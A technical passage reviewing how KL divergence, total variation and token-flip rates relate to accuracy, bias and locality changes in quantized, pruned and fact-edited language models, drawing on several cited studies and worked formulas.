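The number of flips follows the movement of the margins. A token flips when its margin $g$ moves down by more than its own size, so only positions with small margins are at risk. Let $\rho$ be the share of positions per nat of margin, close to zero. If margins move by $|\Delta g|$ on average, a share of about $\rho\,|\Delta g|$ of all positions is within reach of a flip. About half of those margins move down and flip, and the other half move up and don't. Felicio writes the average movement as $A\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, where $A$ describes how strongly an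 edit of a given KL disturbs the margins. This gives

$$\text{flip}\;\approx\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|\;=\;\frac{\rho A}{\sqrt{2}}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The measurements fit the square-root relation well. When Felicio fitted flips to a power of KL, the average exponent was between 0.48 and 0.53 on each of the five collections, close to the predicted 0.5. For a given model and text, all nine kinds of alteration fell on nearly the same curve, with average deviations of at most 5.5 percent. The relation holds up to about 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit models. Above 1 nat, flips are about a fifth more frequent than predicted, and the relation fails completely with 2-bit weights, where 94 to 100 percent of tokens flip.

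An independent study supports the idea that flips happen mainly where margins are small. In *The Vulnerability Window*, Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026) quantized reward models and recorded which of two replies each one preferred. In 89 to 100 percent of the cases where the preference changed, the original margin was less than twice the typical size of the quantization noise.

Improvements therefore look larger in KL divergence than in decisions. Felicio tested Gemma 3 models that Google had trained to tolerate 4-bit weights. This training cut KL divergence to between 29 and 57 percent of its level under ordinary 4-bit compression, but cut flips only to between 55 and 77 percent.

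### Why total variation matches the flip rate

Across all 802 copies, the median ratio of the flip rate to the average total variation was 1.05, and 95 percent of copies had a ratio between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.04 therefore means that about 4 percent of top tokens have changed, and this conversion needs no fitted constant. Total variation tracks the flip rate in this way because both grow in proportion to ε.

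That explains why the two quantities are proportional, but not why the ratio is close to one. Consider positions where only two tokens compete, and let $p$ be the probability of the leading one. If the margin moves by a small amount $|\Delta g|$, then $p$ changes by $p(1-p)\,|\Delta g|$, which is also the total variation. Averaging over positions whose margins are evenly spread gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{TV}]\;\approx\;\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|\int_0^\infty p(1-p)\,dg\;=\;\tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho\,\mathbb{E}|\Delta g|$$

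The integral is exactly one half because $p(1-p)$ is the slope of $p$ with respect to the margin, and $p$ rises from 1/2 to 1 as the margin grows. This gives total variation the same expression as the flip rate, even though total variation adds up small changes in probability at many positions and the flip rate counts complete changes at a few.

Real text differs from this simple case in two ways that roughly offset each other. Larger margins are less common than very small ones, which lowers the ratio of total variation to flips. Tokens outside the leading pair also gain and lose probability, which raises the ratio. It was 1.00 on GSM8K and 1.21 on Wikipedia text, where many tokens are plausible at most positions.

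The ratio near one is an empirical fact about how compression spreads its changes, and no theorem guarantees it. Felicio proves only that a flip requires a total variation of at least half the top token's lead in probability. This limit is loose, since the altered copies typically had about 16 percent of the flips it allows. Felicio reproduced the ratio to within about 4 percent, on average, by adding random noise to the reference models' logits, without using any measured flips or total variation from compressed copies.

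### Why the same KL means different numbers of flips

The constant in the square-root relation differs for each combination of model and text. Across the 54 combinations, it ranged from 0.130 to 0.565 flips per unit of √KL, so a score of 0.01 nats could mean that 1.3 percent of tokens changed or that 5.7 percent did. For a single model, changing only the text could alter the constant by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6.

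Most of this variation arises because flips at each position depend on the square root of the divergence there, but reports average the divergence over all tokens before the reader can take the root. Suppose every token in a 100-token text has a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. The average KL is 0.01, and the average square root is 0.1. If instead four tokens have 0.25 nats each and the other 96 have none, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.02. At Felicio's typical rate of about half a flip per unit of average square root, about 5 percent of tokens would flip in the first text and about 1 percent in the second.

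Felicio separates the effect with an exact identity, in which bars mark averages over tokens:

$$\frac{\text{flip}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}\;=\;\frac{\text{flip}}{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\overline{\mathrm{TV}}}{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}\;\cdot\;\frac{\overline{\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}}}{\sqrt{\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}}$$

The first factor, the ratio of flips to total variation, is near one. The middle factor, which Pinsker's inequality caps at 0.71, stayed between 0.44 and 0.51 for every combination of model and text. The last factor equals one if every token has the same divergence, and it falls as the divergence is concentrated in fewer tokens. It was 0.38 on GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens, and 0.75 on Wikipedia text. This factor accounted for 70 percent of the variation in the constant.

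The llama.cpp figures for a 4-bit Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text (0.031 nats and 8.1 percent flips) provide a rough independent check on Felicio's results. They give 0.46 flips per unit of √KL, equal to Felicio's median for Wikipedia text. On a text like GSM8K, the same 0.031 nats would mean far fewer flips.

### Comparing two compressed models

The averaging effect matters most when someone compares scores from different reports. Felicio took all pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 percent and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence.

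| The two copies come from | Wrong order by KL | Wrong order by total variation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model and the same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| The same model but different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and different texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

KL therefore reliably ranks compression methods by how many tokens they change within a report that uses one model and one text. This explains why Dutta and colleagues found a high correlation within MMLU. Across reports, a ranking by KL is wrong for about one pair in nine. Felicio recommends total variation for these comparisons, or counting flips where an evaluator can run both models on the task, since that takes no more work than computing a divergence.

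Total variation also predicted agreement between models in a working speculative decoding system, where a small draft model proposes tokens and a larger model accepts or rejects them. Felicio tested two Qwen3 models in 12 pairings with draft models. Total variation predicted the share of accepted tokens with average errors of 1.1 to 2.4 percent. Predictions from KL were off by 2.5 to 5.1 percent on mathematics and by about 18 to 22 percent on code, because their constants came from other kinds of text.

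### Predictions registered in advance

Felicio developed most of the analysis while looking at the data, so the stronger evidence comes from two tests whose criteria Felicio fixed before generating the results. One used a new kind of text, Python code written by eight of the 19 models. The exponent was close to one half in all eight, and the ratio of flips to total variation was between 0.98 and 1.05. The registered range for that ratio was wide, 0.76 to 1.29, so the narrow spread of the results is more convincing than the fact that they fell within the range.

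Three predictions about KL did badly on code. The middle factor of the identity stayed in its expected range for only four of the eight models, and the predicted number of flips per unit of √KL was within 15 percent of the actual number for only three. The prediction that every kind of compression would stay within 5.5 percent of one curve failed for all eight models, with deviations of up to 43 percent. That criterion was too strict, since only 38 percent of the original combinations would have met it, but the typical deviation was also three times as large as before, at 7.5 percent. The typical deviation was only 2.7 percent when measured against total variation, a comparison that Felicio had not registered.

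The other test used three new models and four kinds of text, and included compressed models running on software that people use in practice. The exponent held in all 12 combinations, and 37 of the 38 compressed models run on that software had a ratio of flips to total variation within the expected band. However, the median ratio on code fell below the registered minimum of 0.99 for both Mistral-Nemo (0.91) and Granite (0.987). Mistral-Nemo's ratios also varied too widely on code and Wikipedia text. When Felicio used one text to predict flips on another, predictions from total variation were off by 9.5 to 15.6 percent and those from KL by 34 to 53 percent. Total variation exceeded the registered limit of 10 percent for Mistral-Nemo. One popular 8-bit format, FP8, remains untested because most of its runs produced invalid numbers.

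The ratio of flips to total variation is not always close to one outside these tests. In *Sirius-Tiamat*, Khan and Tiwari (2026) compressed a small model that chooses among listed options. On familiar kinds of question, rounding the weights produced 0.92 flips per unit of total variation, but deleting layers produced only 0.07. Deleting layers changed the model's confidence but usually not its first choice, so total variation was high and flips were rare. On unfamiliar questions, where the top two options were often nearly tied, rounding produced 1.83 flips per unit.

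The ratio also applies only if both figures come from the same positions. *Accuracy is Not Enough* reports a 4-bit model with a total variation of 0.56 but only 4.84 percent flips. That total variation is for the next token after the prompt, while the flips are changes in which listed answer the model scored highest.

### Whether the changes have a direction

The formula for flips assumes that about half of the small margins move down. Felicio checked this for 372 copies at positions where the margin was less than 1 nat. The median share of margins that moved down was 0.504, and for 90 percent of copies it was between 0.488 and 0.523. No kind of compression stood out. For a given KL, compression also moved the margins by about as much as random noise did. Its changes are therefore close to unsystematic, in the sense that they neither weaken nor strengthen the model's close decisions overall.

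*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) reports similar evidence from a different kind of language model, which fills in many tokens at once. Quantization flipped 47 percent of nearly tied tokens in one model and 51 percent in another, as it would if the noise had no preferred direction. But the effect isn't always symmetric. In Khan and Tiwari's model, rounding to 4 bits lowered the margins by a roughly constant 0.43 nats, and rounding to 3 bits lowered them by 1.23.

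Symmetric margins are also weaker evidence than they may seem, because a margin measures the lead of whichever token was ahead. Suppose an edit favours "yes" on every question. It raises the margin where "yes" was ahead and lowers it where "no" was ahead. If each was ahead half of the time, the share of margins that fell would be 0.5, even though every change was towards "yes". Felicio's figure also averages all close decisions in general text, so a shift in a few refusals would hardly affect it.

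Compression can shift a single behaviour substantially. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, measures of text quality improved or fell by less than 2 points, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. Kadadekar did not measure KL, so these results don't contradict Felicio's, but they are a reason not to assume that compression leaves every behaviour balanced.

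The location of the changes is more predictable than their direction. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, compared the errors of different quantization methods on the same texts and found an average correlation of 0.82, so the methods tend to go wrong on the same inputs. Undirected noise can still make a model's known faults more common, because a narrow decision usually flips to the closest alternative, which is often a mistake the model already made sometimes. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) gives this explanation for quantized agents, whose failures were almost all of kinds the original models had already shown.

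Felicio's results cover only compression and random noise. For fine-tuning and adapters (small sets of extra weights trained for a task), Felicio warns that the relation "must be checked, not assumed". One can reasonably infer that deliberate edits are more likely to break the symmetry, though Felicio did not test this. Someone who removes refusal or trains a model on one kind of example chooses the change for its effect on particular outputs, so the individual shifts are less likely to cancel.

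The derivation above also suggests that if a lopsided edit lowered every small margin, all the positions within reach would flip instead of half of them, and the flip rate would be about twice the total variation. If the edit raised every small margin, almost nothing would flip, although the total variation would be the same.

### Equal scores and unequal accuracy

Two compressed copies with the same KL divergence and the same number of flips on the same text can differ greatly in quality. In a solution to a maths problem, one flip might replace "so" with "therefore", and another might change a digit that every later step depends on. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while Wanda also considers how large each weight's inputs usually are. On GSM8K, both pruned copies had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate,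 but magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 points and Wanda raised it by 4.8.

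## Compression experiments: whether the changed answers get better or worse

The two pruned copies of Gemma changed about the same number of tokens, but one became much worse at mathematics and the other slightly better. A benchmark score depends on how many answers change and how many of those changes are improvements. Nikolić and colleagues tested how well KL divergence reflects each in compressed models that people download and run.

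### KL divergence and benchmark scores

Nikolić and colleagues collected 28 compressed copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a programming model. The copies use between 1.9 and 9.8 bits per weight. They tested every copy on benchmarks in programming, following instructions, using software tools and mathematics, and averaged the results into a composite score between 0 and 1. They then used rank correlation to compare the composite with each copy's average KL divergence on Wikipedia text. The correlation is −1 if a lower KL always goes with a higher score, and close to 0 if the two orderings are unrelated.

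| Copies compared | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 copies) | −0.86 (41 copies) |
| Close to the original | 0.00 (17 copies) | −0.24 (16 copies) |
| More damaged | −0.80 (11 copies) | −0.94 (25 copies) |

The copies close to the original have a KL of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral. Neither correlation in that row is statistically significant; chance alone could easily produce either one.

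The strong correlation over all copies therefore comes mainly from the badly damaged ones. The most heavily compressed copy of Devstral has a KL of 3.5 nats and a composite score of 0.09, whereas copies close to the original score about 0.70. Almost any measure of damage would rank those correctly. But people who want a good compressed model usually choose among copies close to the original, and KL was little use for that choice. The Qwen copy with the highest score in the collection (0.731) had a KL of 0.050 nats, about six times that of the copy with the lowest KL, which scored 0.724.

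ByteShape, which employs all four researchers, made that top-scoring copy. The company has an interest in the result because its copies tend to have a relatively high KL for their scores. Two of the 17 Qwen copies close to the original are ByteShape's. Without them, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.28 instead of 0.00. A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance with 15 copies, but the change shows how much two copies can affect the result in such a small group. None of the 16 Devstral copies came from ByteShape.

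### How much the missing correlation proves

With 16 or 17 copies, a correlation has to reach about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant. Nikolić and colleagues give 95 percent confidence intervals of −0.53 to 0.54 for Qwen and −0.63 to 0.33 for Devstral. These intervals are wide enough that KL could still be moderately useful for ranking the copies, and Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the true correlation to be zero.

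The grouping also favours a null result, because Nikolić and colleagues chose each KL cutoff so that the correlation below it was not significant. To check that this choice had not created the finding, they defined closeness by quality instead, keeping only copies with at least 99 percent of the reference model's composite score. The correlations were −0.07 for 18 Qwen copies and −0.23 for 22 Devstral copies. This avoids the circular cutoff, but the copies in each group then have nearly the same score, which leaves little variation for KL to predict. When they also included copies that had lost up to 2.5 percent of the score, the correlations became significant again, at −0.55 and −0.47.

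Noise in the benchmark scores also makes the result harder to interpret. Of the 17 Qwen copies, 16 scored within 1.6 points of one another on a 100-point scale, and 15 of the 16 Devstral copies scored within 1 point. Two Devstral copies from different publishers had the same format, size and KL (0.0027 nats), but one scored 71.1 and the other 69.7. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki et al., 2026) measured how much results vary when the model hasn't changed. Running Llama 3.1 8B a second time changed 1.3 percent of its outcomes from right to wrong or the reverse, and running it on different hardware or software changed up to 2.8 percent.

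Such changes limit how finely a benchmark can rank models. If two equally good copies differ in their outcomes on a share $r$ of $N$ questions, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{r/N}$. For 1,000 questions and a share of 5 percent, that is 0.7 percentage points. A composite of several benchmarks is less noisy, but the copies in this group may still be too similar in quality for anything to rank them reliably. Repeated runs would help settle this. If the copies kept the same order from run to run and KL still failed to match it, the mismatch would clearly be due to KL.

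### Other versions of the score

A poor choice of text or averaging method could also explain the missing correlation, so Nikolić and colleagues tried 14 versions of the score. They replaced the mean KL with the median and with the 90th and 99th percentiles, compared perplexities in several ways, counted how often the top tokens matched, and used contexts of 8,192 tokens instead of 512. They also scored only the reply tokens on a mixture of instructions, conversations, programming tasks and mathematics problems. Every version correlated strongly with quality across all copies, but none had a correlation stronger than 0.25 among those close to the original.

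The 14 versions all use the same copies and the same noisy benchmark scores, so they aren't independent confirmations. Three of them are the difference, the ratio and the log-ratio of two perplexities, which always rank the copies in the same order. The test does make it unlikely that the Wikipedia text caused the weak correlations, since scoring replies to realistic prompts gave correlations of only −0.03 and −0.21.

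Some individual benchmarks were exceptions. Among the Qwen copies close to the original, lower KL went with higher scores on mathematics problems presented as pictures when the model could reason at length before answering (correlation −0.51). The correlation on MMLU was similar (−0.54), but Nikolić and colleagues left MMLU out of the Qwen composite because the model often ignored the required answer format, so the score partly measured formatting.

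KL was also a weak indicator of whether a copy passed a particular problem. Nikolić and colleagues computed it for five Qwen copies on each response to LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The typical KL was only 8 to 22 percent higher on problems that a copy failed than on those it passed.

They then paired one copy with each of five others and looked at the problems that exactly one of the two solved, between 163 and 190 per pair. If KL indicated which copy to trust, the copy with the lower KL on a problem should usually have been the one that solved it. The lower-KL copy solved the problem only 42 to 49 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance. The design limits what can be concluded from this, because the copy common to all five pairs had two to eight times the KL of its partners on Wikipedia text, and so probably had the higher KL on most of the programming problems too. Picking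 the lower-KL copy would then nearly always mean picking the partner, and the test would mostly measure which copy was better at programming.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain their results by separating the number of changed outcomes from the balance between good and bad changes. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ questions, each either passed or failed. Let $g$ be the number of gains, where the reference model fails and the compressed copy passes, and let $l$ be the number of losses, where the reverse happens. The copy then passes $g-l$ more questions than the reference model. The volume of change is $V=g+l$, and the share of changes that are improvements is $f=g/V$. Since $g=fV$ and $l=(1-f)V$, the difference $g-l$ equals $V(2f-1)$, and therefore

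$$\text{new score}=\text{old score}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}$$

If half of the changed outcomes are improvements, the score stays the same no matter how many outcomes change. Suppose a reference model passes 700 of 1,000 questions. One copy changes 100 outcomes, of which 50 are improvements, so its score remains 0.70. Another changes only 40 outcomes, of which 10 are improvements, so its $f$ is 0.25 and its score is 0.70 + 40 × (−0.5)/1,000 = 0.68. The second copy scores lower even though its outcomes match the reference model's more often.

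The volume $V$ is the same quantity as the flips that Dutta and colleagues counted, and the formula shows why accuracy can hide them. The formula is exact for benchmarks scored by the share of questions passed. It is only approximate for MMLU and the tool-use benchmark, because their official scores are averages over categories of different sizes.

The next table gives the rank correlation of KL with each part of the formula, taking all the benchmarks together.

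| Copies compared | Volume, Qwen | Share improved, Qwen | Volume, Devstral | Share improved, Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original | 0.94 | −0.14 | 0.55 | −0.41 |
| All | 0.97 | −0.70 | 0.92 | −0.86 |

Among copies close to the original, KL tracked the volume of change very well for Qwen and moderately well for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of improvements was not significant for either model. The evidence that KL carries no information about that share is fairly good for Qwen but weaker for Devstral, where the correlation of −0.41 across 16 copies could reflect a real relationship. On two individual benchmarks, the share of improvements did fall significantly as KL rose. These were the picture problems with reasoning for Qwen (−0.52) and MMLU for Devstral (−0.67).

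The share of improvements, $f$, must eventually fall as the damage to a copy increases. A copy that fails every question can only have losses, so its $f$ is zero. Even before that point, heavy random damage is much more likely to spoil a correct solution than to fix a wrong one. KL then predicts quality because large changes are nearly always bad.

The kind of task may also matter. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that a small deviation in a mathematical solution can carry through to the final answer, whereas many different programs can meet the same specification. That would explain why KL had some predictive value on the picture problems and none on the programming benchmarks. This is still a conjecture, because ordinary written mathematics problems showed no such correlation in the same group of copies.

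Kübler and colleagues show more clearly why direction matters, because they tested Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions and checked whether losses significantly outnumbered gains. They compared a copy in the 8-bit format FP8 with one that kept the original weights but stored its cache of earlier computations in 8 bits. Outcomes changed on 8.7 percent of questions for the first copy and 9.0 percent for the second. In the first, gains and losses nearly cancelled, at about 1,100 each. The second had about 1,240 losses and 1,040 gains, which lowered accuracy by 0.79 points. If gains and losses were equally likely, the chance of so large an excess of losses would be only about 1 in 60,000. Improvements made up 50 percent of the changed outcomes in the first copy and 46 percent in the second, a small difference that was enough to turn a harmless change into a real loss of accuracy.

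### Whether a KL below 0.01 means no damage

Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh seem to contradict Nikolić and colleagues in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*. In their noise experiment, every model kept its original accuracy as long as KL stayed below 0.01 nats. They also found that just beyond this range accuracy fell roughly in proportion to KL, which they write as

$$\frac{\text{new score}}{\text{old score}}\approx 1-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}$$

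Here $\alpha$ is a constant that they estimate for each model by compressing it once and running the benchmarks. They then use it to work out how far they can compress that model while keeping, say, 99 percent of its score.

The two findings are compatible because Helcig and colleagues asked whether a low KL indicates that a model has kept its abilities, while Nikolić and colleagues asked whether KL can rank models that have all kept them. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a KL of 0.0172 nats kept 97.94 percent of the original score, a loss of about 1.2 percent for each 0.01 nats. At that rate, two copies whose KL differs by 0.005 nats should differ in score by about 0.6 percent. Helcig and colleagues put the natural variation of uncompressed models between runs at about 1 percent, so a single run could easily reverse their order.

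Helcig and colleagues measured one case in which the model with the lower KL scored worse. One 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B had a KL of 0.0244 nats and kept 99.9 percent of the original score, while another had a KL of 0.0150 nats but kept 99.5 percent. They use divergence scores because benchmarks, which they call a "blunt instrument" for models this close to the original, can't distinguish between them. *G²PTQ* (2026), another paper on quantization, reports KL for a similar reason, which is that the drop in accuracy at 4 bits is often marginal.

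This is a fair defence of KL as a measure of fidelity. If the aim is to stay close to the original model, a copy with a lower KL is better, even if no benchmark detects the benefit, but it isn't necessarily better at any task. The distinction matters for practical advice. The practitioner's guide *measuring model quantisation quality with kl divergence* (2026) gives rough bands, such as 0.01 to 0.05 nats for typical 4-bit copies, and calls them "ranking aids, not quality verdicts". That is sound for ranking copies by closeness to the original, which KL does reliably for one model and one text. For benchmark quality, the results of Nikolić and colleagues suggest nearly the opposite, since KL could identify badly damaged copies but could not rank the good ones.

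A limit of 0.01 nats would also reject many good copies. Of the 17 Qwen copies close to the original, 15 had a KL above 0.01, and the best-scoring one had a KL five times that high. The drop in score at a given KL also varies between models. The copy of Llama-3.3-70B lost 0.1 percent of its score at 0.0244 nats, while the smaller Llama lost 2.1 percent at 0.0172. The figures from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Helcig and colleagues compute KL from only the ten most probable tokens.

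The limit also may not apply to deliberate edits, which are more likely than random noise to push many answers the same way. But even compression can produce a directional shift that accuracy doesn't reveal. Helcig and colleagues measured how much Qwen3-8B wrote while reasoning about 1,319 school mathematics problems, with three attempts at each. The original used 2,051 tokens on average and got 94.1 percent of its answers right. A uniform 4-bit copy got 94.6 percent right but used 2.9 percent more tokens, an increase far too consistent to be due to chance. The increase remained among problems that both models solved on every attempt. A milder copy, with 5.7 bits per weight, showed no increase and had a very low KL of 0.0023 nats, so KL was a good guide in this case.

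### Changes in social bias

Compression also changes how models respond to questions about social groups. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) combined 13 existing tests of social bias into a set of about 85,000 questions. They put these to ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and to five quantized copies of each. Some questions were multiple-choice, such as those from BBQ, which describe an ambiguous situation where the correct answer is that nobody can tell who did what. Others asked for free text, which another model, Llama Guard 3, labelled as safe or unsafe.

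They compared bias scores, not divergence scores, but these averages can hide changes in the same way. Even where the bias score had not changed significantly, 13 to 14 percent of responses flipped on BBQ and a word association test, and 21 percent flipped on a test of multi-turn conversations. A flip here means a different answer or, for free text, a change between biased and unbiased. As in the compression experiments above, flips were most common where the original model was unsure. On BBQ, 21 percent of the least certain answers changed, compared with 6 percent of the most certain.

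The 21 percent figure depends on Llama Guard's imperfect labels. A human annotator checked 200 pairs of responses from three other free-text tests and agreed with only 64 percent of the changes that Llama Guard had reported, so Hua and colleagues regard the flip rates on some tests as upper limits. But the annotator also found a change in 12 percent of the pairs that Llama Guard had labelled as unchanged. The figures of 13 to 14 percent don't depend on these labels, because they come from questions with fixed options.

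The bias score changed significantly in 11.4 percent of the comparisons, after correction for the large number of tests. These changes went in both directions and centred on zero. Overall, the study shows unsystematic change hidden behind stable averages rather than a consistent drift towards more or less bias.

That conclusion applies to quantized models in general, but a single copy can still shift in one direction. In one 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the share of biased answers to BBQ questions rose by 18.6 percentage points for questions about men and 17.0 points for questions about women, so the copy had not just come to favour one sex over the other. Hua and colleagues picked out the largest shifts from many comparisons, some of which rest on only a few dozen questions. These two rest on 732 and 1,664 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Across all 50 copies, the average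 change for men was only 1.6 points.

Other researchers have more often found changes that lean in one direction. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that quantization tends to increase stereotyping and unfairness while making the models' output less toxic. Hua and colleagues describe the paper's results as mixed across models, and they attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to differences in the tests and in how answers were extracted. The evidence of a one-way change is stronger for refusals, because Kadadekar found that they dropped while text quality stayed stable in seven of the 11 copies in two popular 4-bit formats.

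## Fact-editing benchmarks: measuring spillover onto unrelated prompts

Unlike compression, a fact edit is aimed at a particular answer, so an evaluator knows in advance which wrong answer is most likely to turn up on other prompts and can look for it.

A language model will normally complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME, which changes one weight matrix so that the model answers "Paris" instead. A good edit also works when the question is reworded, and it leaves unrelated answers unchanged, a requirement called locality or specificity. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines locality by comparison with the original model, so even a wrong answer should stay the same if it is unrelated to the edit.

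### How an edit reaches other prompts

ROME treats the matrix $W$ as a lookup table. When the model reads the subject's name, the layer computes a vector $k_*$, the key, and $W$ turns it into another vector, the value, which carries facts about the subject to later layers. ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then corrects $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. The correction uses a matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, to disturb common keys as little as possible. It follows from ROME's formula for the new matrix $\hat W$ that the layer's output for any other key $k$ changes by

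$$(\hat W-W)\,k=\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and close to 0 for a key that has little in common with it. The vector that follows the fraction is the same for every prompt, so a single edit always pushes the layer's output along the same line. Where the fraction is positive, the push is towards the value that produced "Paris". Later layers may absorb a small push. After thousands of edits, many pushes overlap and become harder to tell apart.

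Meng and colleagues already used KL divergence within the edit. While searching for $v_*$, ROME penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as the same kind of thing. This penalty covers only one prompt about the edited subject and no prompts about other subjects.

### Checking answers against a key

CounterFact, a benchmark from the same paper, pairs each edit with prompts about other subjects that share the original answer. One edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English. A paired prompt is "The native language of Montesquieu is", and the edited model passes if it still gives "French" a higher probability than "English". ZsRE, a set of factual questions, has no such pairs of answers. Evaluators instead feed the edited model the reference answer by teacher forcing and count how many of the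 answer's tokens the model ranks first. Researchers still use scores of this kind; *MuEdit* (2026), for example, measures locality by top-1 accuracy on unrelated prompts.

Liu and colleagues show that the answer key can be a poor representation of the original model. On 2,000 ZsRE questions, the answers of an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as judged by another model, agreed with the key only 33 percent of the time. Even among the answers that agreed, only 0.5 percent matched the key's wording exactly. On the questions where its answers disagreed with the key, the model still ranked 37.6 percent of the reference tokens first, because the beginning of a name often makes the rest predictable.

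The next table shows results after 2,000 ZsRE edits. MEMIT extends ROME to several layers and many simultaneous edits. AlphaEdit adds a projection meant to preserve a sample of other knowledge, and AdaEdit is another method in the same family.

| Model | Reference tokens ranked first | KL (nats) | Top token unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.6% | 0 | 100% |
| MEMIT | 43.3% | 0.59 | 46.0% |
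| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 0.92 | 32.6% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 2.19 | 13.8% |

AdaEdit changed the top token on 86 percent of unrelated questions, yet it had the best locality when scored against the answer key, better even than making no edit. A likely reason is that the edits taught the model to give only short answers, like those in the answer key. Exact matches rose from 0.2 to 10.0 percent after AdaEdit, which fits this explanation, though Liu and colleagues did not test it. If it is right, part of the KL in the table reflects a change of style rather than lost knowledge.

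### Comparing the edited model with the original

Besides KL at the last token of the query, Liu and colleagues propose a measure that is easier to interpret. If $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ most probable tokens before the edit and $S_k^*$ the set afterwards, then

$$\text{overlap}_k=\frac{|S_k\cap S_k^*|}{k}$$

With $k=1$, the average overlap is one minus the flip rate. Larger values of $k$ also detect changes among the runners-up, but the measure ignores their order and probabilities.

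On CounterFact, MEMIT and AlphaEdit had almost the same score for preferring the original answer to the edited one (87.7 and 87.2 percent), but MEMIT had a lower KL divergence (0.43 nats, compared with 0.63) and kept the same top token on more prompts (76.8 percent, compared with 71.2). Rankings of ten editing methods were also more consistent across the two datasets when based on KL or top-1 overlap than on exact-match accuracy. Kendall's τ (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.75 for KL, 0.97 for top-1 overlap and 0.28 for exact-match accuracy.

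This is good evidence that KL measures a real property of an editing method. But the case against answer-checking is weaker for other models. When Liu and colleagues gradually weakened the protection of unrelated knowledge in the earlier experiment, Llama's preference score on CounterFact fell only from 89.7 to 87.1 percent. The score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 85.5 to 68.5 percent and ranked all five settings in the right order.

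The experiment's design also favours KL. The protection works by limiting changes in the model's internal vectors, so KL, as a measure of total change, should closely track the strength of the protection whether or not those changes matter to anyone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this strength does not by itself determine locality.

AlphaEdit changed Llama's top token on 29 percent of the unrelated CounterFact prompts, yet the share on which the original answer ranked above the edited one fell only from 89.3 to 87.2 percent. This small fall has been treated as a lack of sensitivity in the preference score, but it may also reflect the direction of the changes. Unless many gains offset the losses, the edited answer seldom moved above the original, and most of the changes were of some other kind.

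WISE had the lowest KL on CounterFact, at 0.09 nats, but only 18 percent of its edits succeeded, so a low KL does not show that an edit worked. Similar KL values can also accompany different flip rates, as Felicio found for compression. AlphaEdit had a KL of 0.63 nats on CounterFact with 29 percent flips, while MEMIT had a KL of 0.59 nats on ZsRE with 54 percent flips.

### KLOD: penalising drift among the other tokens

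*KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) uses KL to train the edit as well as to evaluate it. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer but does not constrain how the remaining probability is divided among the other tokens. As in the earlier formula for top tokens, the KL at the new answer's position can be split into two parts, one for the new answer's probability and one for the proportions among all the other (non-target) tokens. The first part is the intended change, so KLOD penalises only the divergence among the non-target tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to one. At the earlier tokens of the edit prompt, where nothing should change, it penalises the full KL. It also stops raising the new answer's probability once it reaches 85 percent.

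Jeong and colleagues used KLOD to make 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They describe this as sequential editing, but KLOD trains on all the edits together in shuffled batches. On the edited prompts, the KL divergence at the answer was 4.94 nats, but the divergence among the non-target tokens was only 0.15, so nearly all of the 4.94 came from the edit itself. With LocFT-BF, a similar fine-tuning method without KLOD's penalties, the KL divergence at the answer was 15.94 and the divergence among the non-target tokens was 8.97.

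The table below gives the results on unrelated prompts. "Predictions unchanged" compares the edited model with the original, not with an answer key. General ability is the average score on five benchmarks, which was 62.1 for the unedited model.

| Method | KL at prompt tokens (nats) | KL at answer tokens (nats) | Predictions unchanged | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 2.48 | 10.14 | 1.9% | 41.9 |
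| AlphaEdit | 3.54 | 4.81 | 15.8% | 25.5 |
| UltraEdit | 3.22 | 4.52 | 6.4% | 60.8 |
| KLOD | 0.14 | 1.13 | 44.8% | 60.8 |

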